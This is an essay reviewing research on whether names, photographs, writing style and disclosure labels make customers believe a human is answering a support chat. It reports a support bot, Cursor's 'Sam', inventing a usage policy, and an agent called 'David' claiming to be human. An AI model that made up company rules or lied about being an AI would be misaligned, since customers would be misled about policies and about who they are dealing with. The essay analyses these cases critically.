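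Researchers have nevertheless looked for the uncanny valley in chatbots. Ciechanowski, Przegalinska and colleagues took up the idea in an experiment on how people interact with chatbots, *In the shades of the uncanny valley* (2019). Skjuve and colleagues examined whether people feel uneasy when a bot doesn't make clear that it is a bot, in *Help! Is my chatbot falling into the uncanny valley?* (2019). Their bot had no avatar. According to a later summary by Reitter, transparency made no significant difference to how uncanny the conversation felt, but people found it more uncanny when the bot's messages were ambiguous. The experiment had only 28 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect of transparency.

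In *Conformity, Comfortability, and Chatbots*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden, Reitter (2026) tested the full range of human likeness rather than comparing one high and one low level. Reitter first collected 50 artistic profile pictures from a stock library and asked people to rate each one from 0% (an industrial robot) to 100% (a healthy human). The resulting database, HuLA-50, has 2,339 ratings from 83 people, or about 47 per picture.

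A second group then chatted with an LLM-based bot that had one of these pictures and rated how likeable it was. Reitter found that a curve with a rise, a fall and another rise fitted the ratings no better than a straight line or a simple bend. The abstract mentions "all null hypotheses being rejected", but this must be a slip, since Reitter found no evidence against them. How much people liked the bot overall was more closely related to how much they liked what it wrote.

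This evidence is useful because the bot used current technology and the pictures covered a wide range, but it isn't a complete test of Mori's idea. Reitter left out photographs of real people because popular companion chatbots mostly have artwork as profile pictures. The set therefore lacked the most humanlike pictures, for which Mori's idea predicts that liking recovers, and a valley is hard to detect without that recovery. The conversations were also friendly chats, and a customer waiting for a refund may pay even less attention to the artwork.

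Other studies suggest that the reaction depends on the face. *Uncanny valley effects on chatbot trust purchase intention* (2024), a study of e-commerce bots, found that the link between a humanised avatar and eeriness depended on how familiar the avatar was. Reitter reports that, in work by Song and colleagues, a more humanised bot seemed eerier and less trustworthy when it did not resemble a celebrity. Few companies will use a celebrity's face for customer service, but a brand character that customers know from advertisements might have a similar advantage over a stranger's face.

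Neuroscience News' *Realistic AI Avatars Boost Trust in Science Communication* describes an experiment in which nearly 500 people in Germany saw either a very realistic or a cartoonish avatar presenting science. People trusted the realistic avatars more, although the researchers had expected the opposite because of the uncanny valley. This comparison is closer to one between a photograph and a drawing than those in most of the chatbot studies. Perhaps a cartoon seems out of place when the subject is serious. If so, the result might apply more to a bank's bot than to a pizza chain's. The experiment concerned trust in science communication, so it can't show whether a realistic picture makes more customers think a person is answering.

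If the uncanny valley becomes a problem in customer service, it will more likely be with moving faces. *Less Artificial, More Intelligent* describes four experiments on "digital humans", realistic figures that can do the work of a support bot. Commercial products from two vendors "proved to be immature". The researchers also used two more advanced figures in a Wizard-of-Oz study, where hidden people controlled the figures while participants thought AI was in control. This part is better evidence of what such figures may be like in future than of what a company could buy at the time.

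An ordinary photograph of a person largely avoids the unease that almost-human faces can cause, because it shows an actual human being. Any unease would have to come from something else, such as a smiling portrait next to a reply that makes no sense.

### Stock photographs, generated faces and real employees

Most of the chatbot experiments can't show whether photographs work better than drawings. Reani and colleagues compared a photograph of a person with a picture of a computer, so a drawing of the same person might have worked just as well. Raunio compared a picture of a human with a robot and a logo. Cao and colleagues compared human avatars with caricatures, but caricatures exaggerate features as well as being less realistic. It would be better to compare a photograph with a careful drawing of the same face.

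In such an experiment, researchers would make a drawing from a photograph, so that the person's age, expression and clothes were the same in both. Otherwise, any difference in the results might be due to something like a nicer smile. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of a seventh of a standard deviation in perceived humanness, the researchers would need nearly 800 people for each picture.

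Age complicates this question, because a company can't choose a human face for its bot without also choosing an apparent age, and usually a gender. *Bits and Biases* examined whether people apply age stereotypes to a chatbot called "Dave", who appeared as a young or an old man. Participants watched recorded chats and rated Dave's warmth and competence. The first study used AI-generated illustrations, and the second used realistic photographs. Comparing the two studies would be a poor test of photographs against drawings, since different people took part in each.

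If a stock photograph, a generated face and an employee's portrait look equally real, there is little reason to expect them to differ in whether they make customers think, at first glance, that a person is answering. A generated face may avoid the privacy problem that Cao and colleagues raise, because the company doesn't have to use anybody's likeness, but it does nothing to stop customers from taking the bot for a person. A caricature might help with both problems.

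The type of photograph matters when a suspicious customer searches the web for Emma's picture to check whether Emma is real. If it is a stock picture, the customer may find it on other companies' websites and conclude that Emma isn't who she seems to be. If it is a generated face, the customer may find nothing, as she would for many real people. If it shows a real employee, she may find Emma's LinkedIn profile, with the right employer and job title. Although a bot is answering, these accurate details would make her more confident that Emma is typing the replies.

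A bot that uses the portrait of a real employee, Emma, may hand the chat over to her partway through. The portrait is then accurate, but customers may complain to her about promises the bot made.

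## How much do names and faces count once the conversation starts?

A customer sees the agent's name and face before reading any messages. After a few messages, she also knows how fast the agent replies, whether it understands her and whether it remembers what she told it earlier. Researchers have to vary both the picture and the conversation in the same experiment to find out how much the picture still matters by then.

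### A camera for a friend

Go and Sundar (2019), in *Humanizing chatbots*, tested this with 141 people from Mechanical Turk. They asked participants to imagine buying a digital camera for a friend's birthday. Participants booked a time slot, visited an online camera shop and opened its live chat.

The experiment compared two versions of each of three features of the chat (a 2 × 2 × 2 design). An opening message labelled the agent as either a chatbot or a person, and its picture was either a humanlike avatar or a speech bubble. The third feature was "message interactivity", which is how closely each reply follows on from what the customer has just written. According to Penn State's own account, *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown*, the only difference was that the more interactive agent repeated part of the participant's message. If someone wrote that her friend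 travelled a lot, it might have begun "For a friend who travels a lot…", while the less interactive agent would have suggested a camera straight away.

A person typed the replies in all eight combinations, so the label was true for participants who read "person" and false for those who read "chatbot" (a Wizard-of-Oz setup). This makes the label's effect easier to see. But the "unresponsive" agent was also a competent person who merely left out the repetition. Real bots of the time failed in much worse ways, so the experiment is a mild test of what happens when a bot converses badly.

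The study also doesn't test the effect of names. Liebrecht, Sander and van Hooijdonk (2020) point out in *Too Informal?* that the agent introduced itself as Alex whichever picture it had.

Go and Sundar report that responsive messages made up for a plain picture, and that a humanlike picture made up for less responsive messages. If so, the picture and the conversation partly substitute for each other, and a business whose bot already converses well has less to gain from giving it a face. Liebrecht and colleagues add that the picture had no direct effect on social presence in this experiment.

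The label worked differently, because participants who read that a person was answering expected more back-and-forth. An agent that didn't provide it fell short of their expectations, which is called an expectancy violation. Such a violation can also work in a bot's favour, since someone who expects little from a chatbot may be pleasantly surprised when it picks up on what they said.

According to Penn State's account, people were similarly disappointed by an agent with a human avatar and unresponsive messages, and they responded better to an unresponsive agent without the avatar. This seems to conflict with the compensation effect, in which a humanlike picture helps an unresponsive agent. Perhaps the picture made the agent seem more present but also made people less satisfied with it. The experiment is too small to tell. Each combination of picture and messages had about 35 participants,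 so a difference between two combinations would have to be nearly half a standard deviation to reach statistical significance.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to a bot that never says what it is. The label stated that a person was answering, but customers would have to infer this from a photograph. A photograph should therefore raise expectations as much as the label did only among customers who make that inference.

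### Laura's emoticons

Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl looked at three groups of smaller cues in *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents*. The human identity cues were the name "Laura" and a human profile picture. The verbal cues were words like "I" and "me" and phrases like "Oh, I am sorry". The nonverbal cues were emoticons and an "is typing" indicator. Each group could be present or absent, which gave eight designs. Each design had two versions, one for an agent that helped with stress and one for an agent that controlled home devices.

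Seeger and colleagues ran the experiment online with native German speakers and analysed responses from 496 of them. They told everyone that the agent was a computer program, showed them one screenshot of a conversation between the agent and a user, and asked how far the agent had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness, desires, beliefs and emotions. This is a demanding measure of perceived humanness, since you could find Laura's messages charming and still deny that she has free will. The average answer was only 2.58 out of 7.

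| Humanlike cues in the screenshot | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.53 |
| Name and picture | 2.56 |
| Wording | 2.67 |
| Emoticons and typing indicator | 2.10 |
| Name, picture and wording | 2.47 |
| Name, picture, emoticons and typing indicator | 2.85 |
| Wording, emoticons and typing indicator | 2.85 |
| All of them | 2.60 |

The name and picture alone made practically no difference, and neither did the wording alone. Emoticons and a typing indicator alone lowered the rating by 0.57 points, after adjustment for the agent's task, the participant's gender and their general tendency to see human qualities in things. Seeger and colleagues explain that gestures in human communication normally support what somebody is saying. A smiley after an impersonal sentence like "The request has been processed" has nothing to support, and looks odd.

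According to the paper's abstract, this effect "turns positive" when the agent also has a human name and picture or humanlike wording. In those designs, the emoticons and typing indicator raised the rating by 0.30 and 0.23 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experiment gives good evidence that the other cues remove the harm, but not that emoticons then improve the rating.

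Adding all the cues at once brought the rating back to about where it was with no cues. Seeger and colleagues suggest this might be an uncanny valley effect in text alone, but the drop could also be due to chance (p = 0.07), so I would not base a theory on it.

The agent's task mattered more than any combination of cues. The stress adviser scored 0.64 points higher on perceived humanness than the home controller. Seeger and colleagues count customer service among the humanlike tasks, so a support bot may seem more human partly because of its job, whatever its picture.

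The study may understate what a conversation can do, for two reasons. First, participants read a screenshot instead of talking with the agent, and the researchers deliberately kept the quality of its answers the same in every design. Second, the impersonal wording didn't seem impersonal to everyone. When a separate group of 481 people were asked which cues they had noticed, 98% of those who saw the name and picture noticed them, but 48% of those who saw the impersonal wording also reported humanlike verbal cues. Many people apparently see any well-formed reply as humanlike writing, which makes it hard to create a machinelike version for comparison.

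### Red Bull, furniture and the typing delay

In *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?*, Tsai and Chuan (2024) report an experiment run in Taiwan in late 2019, in which 168 participants chatted with working, scripted bots that shared short Red Bull videos. One bot had the human name Xiao-Luo and a picture of a human face. The other was called the Red Bull bot and had a picture of the product. Both bots' greetings stated that they were chatbots. The result gives companies a reason for caution about adding a face by default.

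Each bot also had a sociable and a plain version. The sociable version asked how the participant's day was going, sent emojis and memes, and used her name. The plain version also asked for her name but never used it, and it replied "great" when she said she had liked a video.

On a seven-point scale, the bots with the human name and face averaged 3.83 for warmth, while those with the product picture averaged 5.33. The gap in entertainment ratings was larger, 3.00 against 5.53. Sociable messages raised both ratings overall, but by less (0.56 points for warmth and 0.40 for entertainment). Xiao-Luo, the bot with the human name, was rated much warmer when its messages were sociable (4.46) than when they were plain (3.09), while the product bot's warmth rating hardly changed.

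Tsai and Chuan conclude that a bot with a human name and face needs plenty of conversational cues. Their figures support this, but an easier solution may be to use a non-human portrait. Bots with a picture of a drink seemed warmer on average than even the sociable version of Xiao-Luo, which had a human name and face.

In a pretest, 103 other people rated screenshots of the bots for how humanlike they seemed. Xiao-Luo, with its human face, scored 3.94 and the product bot scored 2.06. So a bot can look more human and still come across as colder. The researchers think participants enjoyed the contrast between chatty messages and an obvious machine. This can't be the whole explanation, since the product bot also seemed far more entertaining than Xiao-Luo when its messages were plain. The experiment used only one human face, which participants may not have liked, or perhaps a can of Red Bull was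 a better fit for hosting Red Bull videos. I doubt the gap would be this large in a chat about a phone bill.

Tsai and Chuan cite an earlier experiment, by Tsai, Liu and Chuan, in which a human name and face had no effect on their own but strengthened the benefit of sociable conversation. That is closer to what Seeger and colleagues found, and it makes the Red Bull result look unusual in size. Both experiments still support improving the bot's messages before its portrait.

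Liebrecht and colleagues varied only how the bot wrote. Their 122 participants each had three conversations with a scripted furniture-shop bot, for example to change an order. The informal bot used emoticons, capital letters, contractions and words like "woohoo" and "awesome", while the formal one wrote sentences like "Is there something to be changed about your order?" Informal writing raised social presence by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.6 standard deviations. That is roughly four times the effect of a photograph on perceived humanness in Reani and colleagues' experiment with an investment adviser, although the two studies measured different things.

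The shop gained little from this. With the informal bot, participants' attitude to the brand was 0.13 points better and their rating of the interaction's quality was 0.26 points lower. Neither difference was significant. Liebrecht and colleagues emphasise an indirect benefit: the informal bot had more social presence, and people who felt more social presence liked the brand and the interaction better. But among people who felt the same social presence, those with the informal bot rated the interaction significantly lower. Something about the style must have put people off enough to roughly cancel the benefit.

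Timing is a conversational cue too. Some designers make a bot wait before it replies, as though it were typing. Gnewuch and colleagues studied response delays in 2018 and, according to Seeger and colleagues, measured perceived humanness, social presence and satisfaction. These outcomes don't show whether people believed a person was answering. Speed may matter more for that belief, since quick replies helped people recognise the survival adviser in Elson and colleagues' study as a bot. A delay would hide that clue, but it would also make customers wait, and Liebrecht and colleagues cite research showing that people use support bots mainly because they are quick.

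### What text can do alone

All these bots either followed scripts or were operated by a person. Scripted bots often revealed that they were bots by misunderstanding something, which LLMs seldom do. The best evidence on how human LLMs can seem comes from Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Unlike most chatbot experiments, these tests directly measure whether people think they are talking to a person.

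Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each participant chat with one partner for five minutes and then asked whether the partner was human. Participants judged GPT-4, an LLM from 2023, to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

Jones and Bergen then ran a harder test, which they reported in 2025 and later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time and had to decide which was the person. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, when the models had a "persona" prompt, an instruction to play a particular kind of person, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without the persona prompt, the models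 did much worse.

The 73% means that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in about three out of four pairs. They had to choose one of two partners, so guessing would have given 50%. The figure doesn't measure how many people would take the model for a person if they met it alone.

For customer service, the effect of the persona prompt is more relevant than the record score. The prompt changed the model's manner of writing but not its fluency, so fluency can't explain the difference. This fits Jones and Bergen's finding in the earlier test that style and social or emotional qualities mattered more than intelligence in the traditional sense.

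Both models are now out of date, but newer tests don't replace these results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 LLMs into chat rooms of four. After three minutes, everyone, including the models, had to say who was human. People still sometimes mistook the models for humans, but there were too few participants for the rate to mean much. The researchers gave everyone a substitute name to keep real names from swaying the judgments, so the test can't measure how much a name would have swayed them.

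*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, but its judges assessed answers that people and the model had written beforehand, so they couldn't ask follow-up questions as a customer can.

### Detecting a machine and getting a refund

A customer seeking a refund may be easier to mislead than a judge in a Turing test, because she isn't trying to spot a machine and may not think about who is answering unless something strikes her as odd. On the other hand, she may assume from experience that any chat window on a company's website has a bot in it, whereas a judge in the three-party test knows that exactly one of the two partners is human. That assumption could make her harder to mislead. We can't tell from the Turing tests which effect is stronger.

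Game bots and customer-service bots also have different aims. In *Human or Not?*, an online game with over 1.5 million users in its first month, people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person. Di Maio and colleagues describe how the designers gave the bots backstories, slang and deliberate mistakes, and made some of them leave mid-conversation. Users recognised a bot only 60% of the time. A company could give its support bot a backstory and a few typing errors, but it would probably not want the bot to leave before the customer had finished.

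Most companies tell their bots how to behave, and "You are Emma, a friendly member of our support team" is a persona of sorts. But a bot that must also be polite, accurate and always on topic will probably write more like the models without the persona prompt. How often it passes for human likely depends on details of its instructions that customers never see.

The subject of the conversation also affects how easily people can tell a human from a bot. Small talk lets a judge test for humour, opinions and a life outside the chat. In a chat about a bill, a human agent may paste in the same stock apology as the bot and refuse to discuss anything else. The customer then has fewer clues, and she may mistake a human for a bot even more often than the judges did.

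### Would a face matter less with a fluent bot, or more?

A bot's writing style generally seems to affect perceived humanness and social presence more than its name or face does. Informal wording had a clear effect on social presence in the furniture experiment. In Reani and colleagues' study, humanlike writing had a slightly larger effect than the photograph and a far larger one than the name. The Red Bull study is the exception, because the human name and face had a negative effect there.

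If the compensation effect holds for LLMs, a face should add even less to these ratings than it used to, because LLMs routinely pick up on what the customer has just said, which took a human operator in 2019.

This is speculation, but when a bot's replies read like a person's, a face could have more effect on whether customers believe a person is answering, even while adding less to how human the bot seems. Once a scripted bot misread a simple question, its photograph was weak evidence of a person. If the text could equally well come from a person or a machine, customers have to rely on whatever else is in the chat window, and a first name and a photograph may be enough to convince them that it's a person.

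Fluent writing may also raise expectations about what a bot can do. A customer who gets a thoughtful, well-phrased reply about her bill might reasonably assume that whoever wrote it can correct the bill. If the bot has no access to the billing system, she will be let down much as Go and Sundar's participants were when a supposed person didn't respond like one. The experiments on expectancy violation tested poor conversation, which is a different failure from talking well but being unable to act.

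None of the experiments described here varies both the bot's name or face and the style of LLM conversation, then asks participants who they think is answering without having told them. A useful experiment would give the same model a human identity or a plain one, with and without a persona prompt, and vary the delay before its replies. If a face raised the share of customers who think a person is answering from 40% to 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 people with the face and as many without it for a good chance of detecting the difference. To detect an equally large difference between the face's effects in two styles of conversation, they would need about four times as many people in total.

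## How often do customers believe a person is answering, and does a label correct them?

*Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal, 2024) reports an experiment run in June 2021 with 194 people on Mechanical Turk. They complained to a fictitious food delivery company about a pizza that had arrived late, cold and different from the one they had ordered. A scripted, pre-LLM bot called Sara handled the complaints, and the researchers then asked everyone who or what they had been chatting with. Earlier experiments on labelling chatbots had not measured this, according to the paper.

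One hundred people read the greeting "My name is Sara, a chatbot from Yummy to Eat", and 94 read it without the words "a chatbot". Of the 94 who saw no label, 25 (27%) thought a human being had answered, 63 chose "computer", "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot", and six didn't know. Given the sample size, the true share of people who take such a bot for a person could plausibly be between 18% and 36%.

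The experiment's instructions probably raised this figure by telling participants that the company would assign them a "customer care representative", which sounds like a person. The choice of participants probably lowered it. They were doing a paid online task, where people naturally expect a computer program, and they were unusually well placed to recognise a bot, since 88% had used one before and 44% had worked in customer service. The experiment had no group who talked to a real agent, so it is unclear how many people would have said "human being" if they had been talking to one.

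The same participants gave Sara an average rating of about 5.3 out of 7 for being humanlike, natural and lifelike, although three-quarters of them had concluded that Sara was a machine. A researcher with only the ratings might have thought that most participants believed Sara was a person.

### What gives a bot away

Before the experiment, van der Goot and colleagues interviewed eight people in their mid-twenties, most of them Czech. Each chatted with Sara first without the label and then with it. After the first chat, seven were quite sure they had dealt with a machine, and the eighth suggested it was a robot with a human supervisor.

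They gave three main reasons. The replies came faster than anyone could type, the bot misunderstood them or asked for information they had already given, and its grammar was too good. An LLM would rarely misunderstand them, but its speed and grammar could still reveal that it's a bot.

The students in Elson and colleagues' survival exercise also mentioned speed and misunderstandings. Those who had been promised a human expert and believed they were talking to one mostly said it was because their partner knew so much about survival. Such knowledge was a poor sign of a human even then, because the bot's answers came from a manual, and LLMs can now answer such questions too.

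The eight interviewees all gave reasons that came from the conversation, but names and pictures can matter too. In an earlier study that van der Goot and colleagues describe, interviewees each tried two of nine customer-service bots. Most thought they had dealt with something non-human, but a few thought they had talked to a person. Names, pictures and gender contributed to the confusion. This fits the idea that a name and face suggest a person until the conversation corrects the impression, but interviews are weak evidence for it because people often can't say accurately why they reached a conclusion.

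### Jill Watson and her colleagues

Students at Georgia Tech had much longer to judge whether a person was answering. In spring 2016, the computer scientist Ashok Goel added a bot to the teaching assistants of an online artificial intelligence course with about 300 students. He named it Jill Watson, after the IBM platform it ran on, and it answered routine questions in the course forum.

Georgia Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant* (2016) reports that Jill often gave odd or irrelevant answers in the first few weeks because it got stuck on keywords. These answers appeared in a separate forum, so students never saw them. By April, Jill was replying to students directly, but only when its confidence in an answer was at least 97%, according to Gizmodo. Goel told the class on 26 April that Jill was an AI.

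Few students, if any, had realised that Jill was a bot, and some had pictured a young PhD student, Digital Trends reports. Jill answered casually, with replies like "Yep!", but its silence when it was unsure probably helped more, because it hid the sort of mistake that gave Sara away. The students also had almost no reason to be suspicious, since in 2016 a teaching assistant was practically always a person. Goel said that "you sort of assume that it's a human", in GBH's *When You're Not Quite Sure If Your Teacher Is Human* (2017). Customers opening a chat window today are less likely to assume that.

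The next term's exercise is more informative. Goel warned his 400 students that some of their teaching assistants might be computers. There were 13 human assistants and two bots, Stacy Sisko and Ian Braun. All but the head assistant used false names, so students couldn't look them up or tell from a name whether an assistant was human. Stacy welcomed new students, often with a comment on their city or employer, and wrote weekly summaries. Ian answered routine questions, again only when its confidence reached 97%.

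At the end of term, the students said who they thought was human. Georgia Tech's *Jill Watson, Round Three* (2017) gives these results:

| Assistant | Share of students who said it was a computer |
|---|---|
| Stacy (bot) | Slightly more than 50% |
| Ian (bot) | 16% |
| Two of the human assistants | More than 10% |

Students of artificial intelligence, who had been looking out for bots for months, suspected Ian only slightly more often than they suspected two human beings. The 16% who were right about Ian may therefore include many lucky guesses. The other 84% did not necessarily believe Ian was a person, because some may not have formed a view. It would help to know how often students suspected the other 11 human assistants, because if they hardly ever did, Ian stood out more than this comparison suggests.

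Many more students recognised Stacy as a computer than recognised Ian, even though Stacy was chattier and responded to what students had written, which usually makes a bot seem more human. One likely reason is that Stacy wrote more, so students had more text in which to notice a pattern. A short chat about a refund is more like Ian's conversations than Stacy's.

GBH reports that one student became suspicious of an assistant who answered a question correctly but quoted material from an earlier semester. The mistake fit the bot, Ian, which drew its answers from previous runs of the course, but a person might also have pasted in an old answer.

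These numbers describe the technology of 2016. In *The Return of Jill Watson*, Goel reports that a newer version, which uses ChatGPT, improves "teaching presence", students' sense that somebody is guiding the course. Teaching presence doesn't measure how many students would take the new Jill for a person if nobody told them it was a bot.

### An e-mail from Sam

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. One of them contacted support, and "Sam" replied by e-mail that the product allowed only "one device per subscription as a core security feature", eWeek reports. Sam was an AI bot that had made up the rule, according to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025).

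The user posted about the e-mail on Reddit and Hacker News, where others believed the policy was real and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised, and the user got a refund. The actual cause was apparently a bug that created unwanted login sessions on slow connections.

Many people who dealt with Sam seem to have believed he was human, according to dev.ua, but nobody counted them. Believing the policy in the e-mail is poor evidence that a customer thought Sam was human, because a customer could know that a bot wrote the e-mail and still assume it described the company's rules correctly. The complaints about the name are more relevant. One user accused the company of passing off an LLM as a person and added "you called him Sam!". But people complained after learning that Sam was a bot, so their complaints don't show what each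 of them thought when they first read the e-mail.

Sam, with only a first name at the end of an e-mail, gave customers less reason to think a person was answering than Emma does in a chat window. But e-mail also hides some of the clues that gave Sara away. The customer doesn't see how quickly the reply was written, and after a single message the bot has had no chance to ask the same question twice. Cursor's customers were software developers, many of whom worked with an LLM every day. If many of them did think Sam was a human employee, experience with AI doesn't do much to prevent the mistake.

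Truell then announced that AI replies to support e-mails "are now clearly labeled as such", as quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. He added that the company used "AI-assisted responses" as a first filter. "AI-assisted" could also cover replies that a person had checked, and a customer might want to know whether a person had checked hers.

Cases like this are easy to miss in the public record. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* describes the invented login policy and the cancelled subscriptions, and classes the harm as false or misleading information. If the policy had been real, the customers Sam answered would have been just as wrong about who wrote to them, but the story would probably not have made the news.

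### David writes a haiku

A complaint from August 2026 looks similar but is much less certain. An American Express customer trying to sort out a double payment on a credit card posted screenshots of the chat on Reddit. According to NDTV, the agent called itself David and, when the customer asked for proof, assured them that it was human.

The customer then asked for a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables. David refused, but produced one after the customer pointed out that this was a haiku. David then went along with more absurd requests. The customer got the payment fixed but was annoyed at "lying and trying to deceive people like this".

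All of this comes from one person's screenshots. The Poke's *This woman's Hurculean effort to break the spirit of an AI* (2026) says the company may not be American Express, and quotes a commenter who suspects that David was a human agent having some fun. Neither outlet reports a reply from the company. An earlier article, PYMNTS's *AI Puts Payments Firms at a Crossroads*, describes American Express as using AI behind the scenes, for example to summarise calls, and leaving moments that need empathy and judgement to people. But that article covers the company's general strategy and doesn't show what happened in this chat.

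The haiku is also inconclusive. An LLM can easily write one on demand, but a human agent could write one too, or paste the request into an AI tool. David kept going along with the absurd requests, which is somewhat better evidence of a bot, because most people at work would have ended the conversation.

Even if David was a bot, the case differs from Sam's because David explicitly claimed to be human, while Sam only had a human name, and because the customer didn't believe the claim. The screenshots therefore don't show a name misleading anyone. They are more relevant to the standard advice for customers who are unsure. EURweb's *Is That Customer Service Agent AI?* recommends asking whether you are speaking with an automated system or a human representative. This is sensible, but it only works if the company has made sure that its bots answer truthfully.

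### People whom customers take for bots

Some callers mistake human agents for AI. Callers regularly ask Jessica Lindsey, who works in a call centre for the customer-service contractor Concentrix, whether she is an AI, or just shout "Speak to a representative!" and hang up. According to a Bloomberg story quoted in Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI*, this tends to happen when she starts reading from a script approved by American Express. The callers have already gone through an automated system by then, so they may think the script is automated too.

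She works by phone, where her voice should help convince customers that she is human. A chat agent has only text, and her name and photo don't prove she is human to a customer who has seen bots with both.

AI writing tools make bots and human agents even harder to tell apart. A Cathay Pacific passenger whose flight to Okinawa was cancelled complained in the airline's chat and received what looked like instructions to an AI system, beginning "Hi, co-pilot". Most people who saw the exchange thought a bot had exposed its instructions. View from the Wing's *Airlines Are Using AI To Manufacture Empathy Instead Of Solving Problems* argues that a human agent had pasted a request for her AI writing tool into the wrong window. This explanation fits the wording better, since an agent would have a reason to greet a co-pilot, but the blog doesn't report any confirmation from the airline.

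If this is right, a person answered the passenger with sentences that came from a machine, so neither "human" nor "bot" fully describes who was answering.

A researcher who counts only the people who take a bot for a human will miss those who take a human for a bot. A customer who assumes every agent is a bot would make no errors by that count, but would be wrong about every human agent. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing test, people judged a real person to be human only 67% of the time. A warning that makes customers more suspicious may reduce one error and increase the other. Georgia Tech's exercise is useful partly because it recorded both.

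### What a name and a photograph are worth as evidence

When a customer opens a chat and sees "Emma" with a photograph, the name and photograph are some evidence about who is answering. The strength of that evidence depends on how often human agents and bots each appear with a name and photograph. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a customer contacts 1,000 companies, and a person answers 300 of the chats and a bot answers 700. Before she looks at the chat window, the chance that a person is answering is 30% (her prior). Suppose also that 80% of the human agents have a name and photograph but only 20% of the bots do. She will see a name and photograph in 240 chats with people (80% of 300) and 140 chats with bots (20% of 700). Seeing them raises the chance that a person is answering from 30% to 63% (240 of 380).

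She can do this calculation faster with odds. Before she looks, the odds that a person is answering are 300 to 700, or 3 to 7. People show the cue four times as often as bots (80% against 20%), so she multiplies the 3 by four and gets 12 to 7, which is again 63%. The factor of four is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strong the evidence is.

Now suppose more companies give their bots a name and photograph, while everything else stays the same.

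| Share of bots with a name and photograph | Chats with people that show them | Chats with bots that show them | Chance that a person is answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 50% | 240 | 350 | 41% |
| 80% | 240 | 560 | 30% |
| 95% | 240 | 665 | 27% |

If bots show a name and photograph as often as people do, the cue doesn't help the customer tell which is answering, and the customer's estimate goes back to 30%. If bots show it more often, the cue becomes slight evidence of a bot.

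Customers don't know these percentages and may be slow to notice when the figures change. Someone who formed her habits when 20% of bots had a name and photograph would still put the chance that a person is answering at 63% when it was actually 30%. She would be most likely to make this mistake while the practice was spreading. A company that adds a photograph to its bot benefits from her outdated belief and makes the photographs of other companies' human agents a little less convincing.

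A company that names its bot is probably more likely to give it a photograph too, so the second cue adds less evidence than the first. If she treated the name and the photograph as independent evidence, each multiplying the odds by four, she would get odds of 48 to 7, or 87%, and her mistake could be even larger.

The real percentages are hard to find. About half of the virtual agents in Söderlund and colleagues' survey had a name, but that was in 2020, and the students may have remembered the more distinctive ones. The share of chats answered by a person, which started at 30% in this example, also varies. It would be higher for a small hotel than for a phone company, and lower on a Sunday evening. It falls as bots take over more of the work. If a person answered only 100 of the 1,000 chats, and 80% of people and bots alike had a name and photograph, the chance that a chat with a name and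 photograph was answered by a person would still be 10%.

### Does a label correct the belief?

In the pizza experiment, 27% of those who saw no label thought Sara was human, compared with 14% of those whose greeting included the words "a chatbot". The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), and Van der Goot and colleagues conclude that the label did not make people more aware that they were dealing with a machine.

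That conclusion is too strong. The test compared the groups on three answers at once: human, non-human and "I do not know". Comparing only how many people said "human" (25 of 94 without the label, 14 of 100 with it) gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would count as significant. This doesn't prove that the label worked, because it is easy to find a significant result by choosing the test after seeing the data. But the best estimate is that the label reduced the share of people who said "human" by about 13 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of 24 points. To have a good chance of detecting a 13-point reduction, the researchers would have needed about 160 people in each group.

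The clearer finding is that few people remembered the label. When asked at the end which greeting they had seen, only 24% of the labelled group chose the one with "a chatbot" in it, while 55% chose the one without and 19% didn't remember. In the unlabelled group, 5% wrongly chose the greeting with the label.

Someone who has forgotten a label may still have noticed it at the time. After a whole chat and several questionnaires, people had to choose between two greetings that differed by only two words. But the interviews suggest that some people did miss the label. Not all eight interviewees noticed it, even though they had just chatted with the same bot without it and answered a question about who or what was at the other end.

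Most people didn't need the label. In the labelled group, 81 people said Sara was non-human but only 24 remembered the label, so at least 57 gave the right answer without remembering it. A label is most useful to the minority who would otherwise mistake the bot for a person, but they may also pay the least attention to the greeting. The paper doesn't break the answers down by whether people remembered the label, so we can't tell whether the 14 people in the labelled group who took Sara for a person missed the label or read it and didn't believe it.

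The label had no significant effect on perceived humanness or social presence. Interviewees still called the bot "Sara" and "she". One said, "She still helped me, even though it's a machine." Those who noticed the label said it saved them the effort of working out who was answering, and one said they no longer needed to be polite or write complicated sentences. A few found Sara's apologies less sincere. But everyone got a full refund, which may have made them unusually forgiving. In other experiments, a label has reduced companies' sales.

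### Wording, placement and timing

"Chatbot" is a plainer label than "virtual assistant", but customers may not use that word themselves. Half of the interviewees described the unlabelled Sara as an artificial intelligence, and two called it a computer or a machine. Van der Goot and colleagues suggest testing other words, longer explanations and labels that appear more than once.

Repeating the label makes sense because a label in the greeting soon scrolls out of view. A customer who wonders ten messages later whether a person is answering will see only the name and picture beside the latest reply. Shi and colleagues' charity bot appeared as either "Jessie" or "Jessie [bot]". In a chat window that repeats the agent's name beside each message, a label attached to the name would be much harder to miss.

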